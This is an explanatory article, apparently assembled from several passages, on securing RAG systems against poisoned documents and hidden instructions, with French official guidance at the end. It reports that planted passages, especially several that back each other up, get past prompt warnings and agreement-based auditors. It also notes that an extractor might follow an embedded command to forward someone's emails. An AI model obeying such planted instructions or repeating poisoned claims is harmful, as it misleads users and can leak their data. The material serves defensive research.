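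Instructions in the prompt gave less protection. When Yu and colleagues told an ordinary system to look for contradictions and ignore suspicious information, the attacks' average success rate on SciFact and Natural Questions fell only from 34% to 24%. The model's reasoning sometimes mentioned a contradiction, but its answer still supported the false claim.

The 2.1% average is not a guarantee, since the success rate was 26.5% in another run on SciFact with a different random sample of 100 questions. When several planted documents supported each other, their false claims reached the final answer 63.3% of the time. The auditor relies on agreement between documents, so it fails for much the same reason as TriShieldRAG's later layers. Yu's team suggests adding evidence from outside the retrieved texts, such as their origin, digital signatures or a verified database.

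These tests included false claims but no hidden instructions. In principle, the separation should help against both, since the extractor should leave out a command to forward someone's emails, which is not a factual claim. But the extractor still processes the command, and might follow it or copy it into the wording of a claim.

A stricter format would reduce this risk. If a shop's extractor could pass on only a whole number of days, an attacker couldn't use it to send a command, but could still send a false number such as "14". An email summary can't be that short, so the better protection there is the one described earlier, which is to let the assistant read mail but not send it.

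### Why these guarantees do not cover dangerous requests

None of these protections provides a comparable guarantee against unsafe answers. RobustRAG's proof limits the effect of a certain number of poisoned passages, but a model can give an unsafe answer even when no passages are poisoned, as happened in the Wikipedia experiments.

Researchers could try to adapt the proof by measuring safety instead of correctness. It might then show that one planted passage can't make a safe answer unsafe. However, each certificate applies to one fixed question, and a user seeking dangerous information can keep rewording the request. The result would also depend on who or what judges safety, and the three classifiers in RAG-Safety-Bench often disagreed.

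Access control and encryption can keep a restricted document about explosives from an ordinary user, but they can't remove what the model learned about explosives in training.

### Official advice in France

The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, published a security guide for RAG systems, *Recommandations de sécurité pour un système d'IA générative à enrichissement contextuel (RAG)*, on 17 November 2026. It covers confidentiality, integrity and availability, as well as how a system accesses, selects and uses outside sources. ANSSI notes that attackers are already using some of the published attacks on these systems.

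On 3 December, the French government's digital directorate, DINUM, issued binding rules for a related technology, AI agents that write software for the state. The sixth rule in its *Doctrine IA n°2* (2026) is that security must never depend solely on instructions given to the AI. Other rules require operators to isolate the environment in which an agent runs and to keep passwords and other secrets within a trusted perimeter. A person must also approve every change to the shared code.

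These rules don't apply to document search itself, but the sixth addresses a weakness that Guo and Wei also found in RAG systems protected only by a warning in the prompt.
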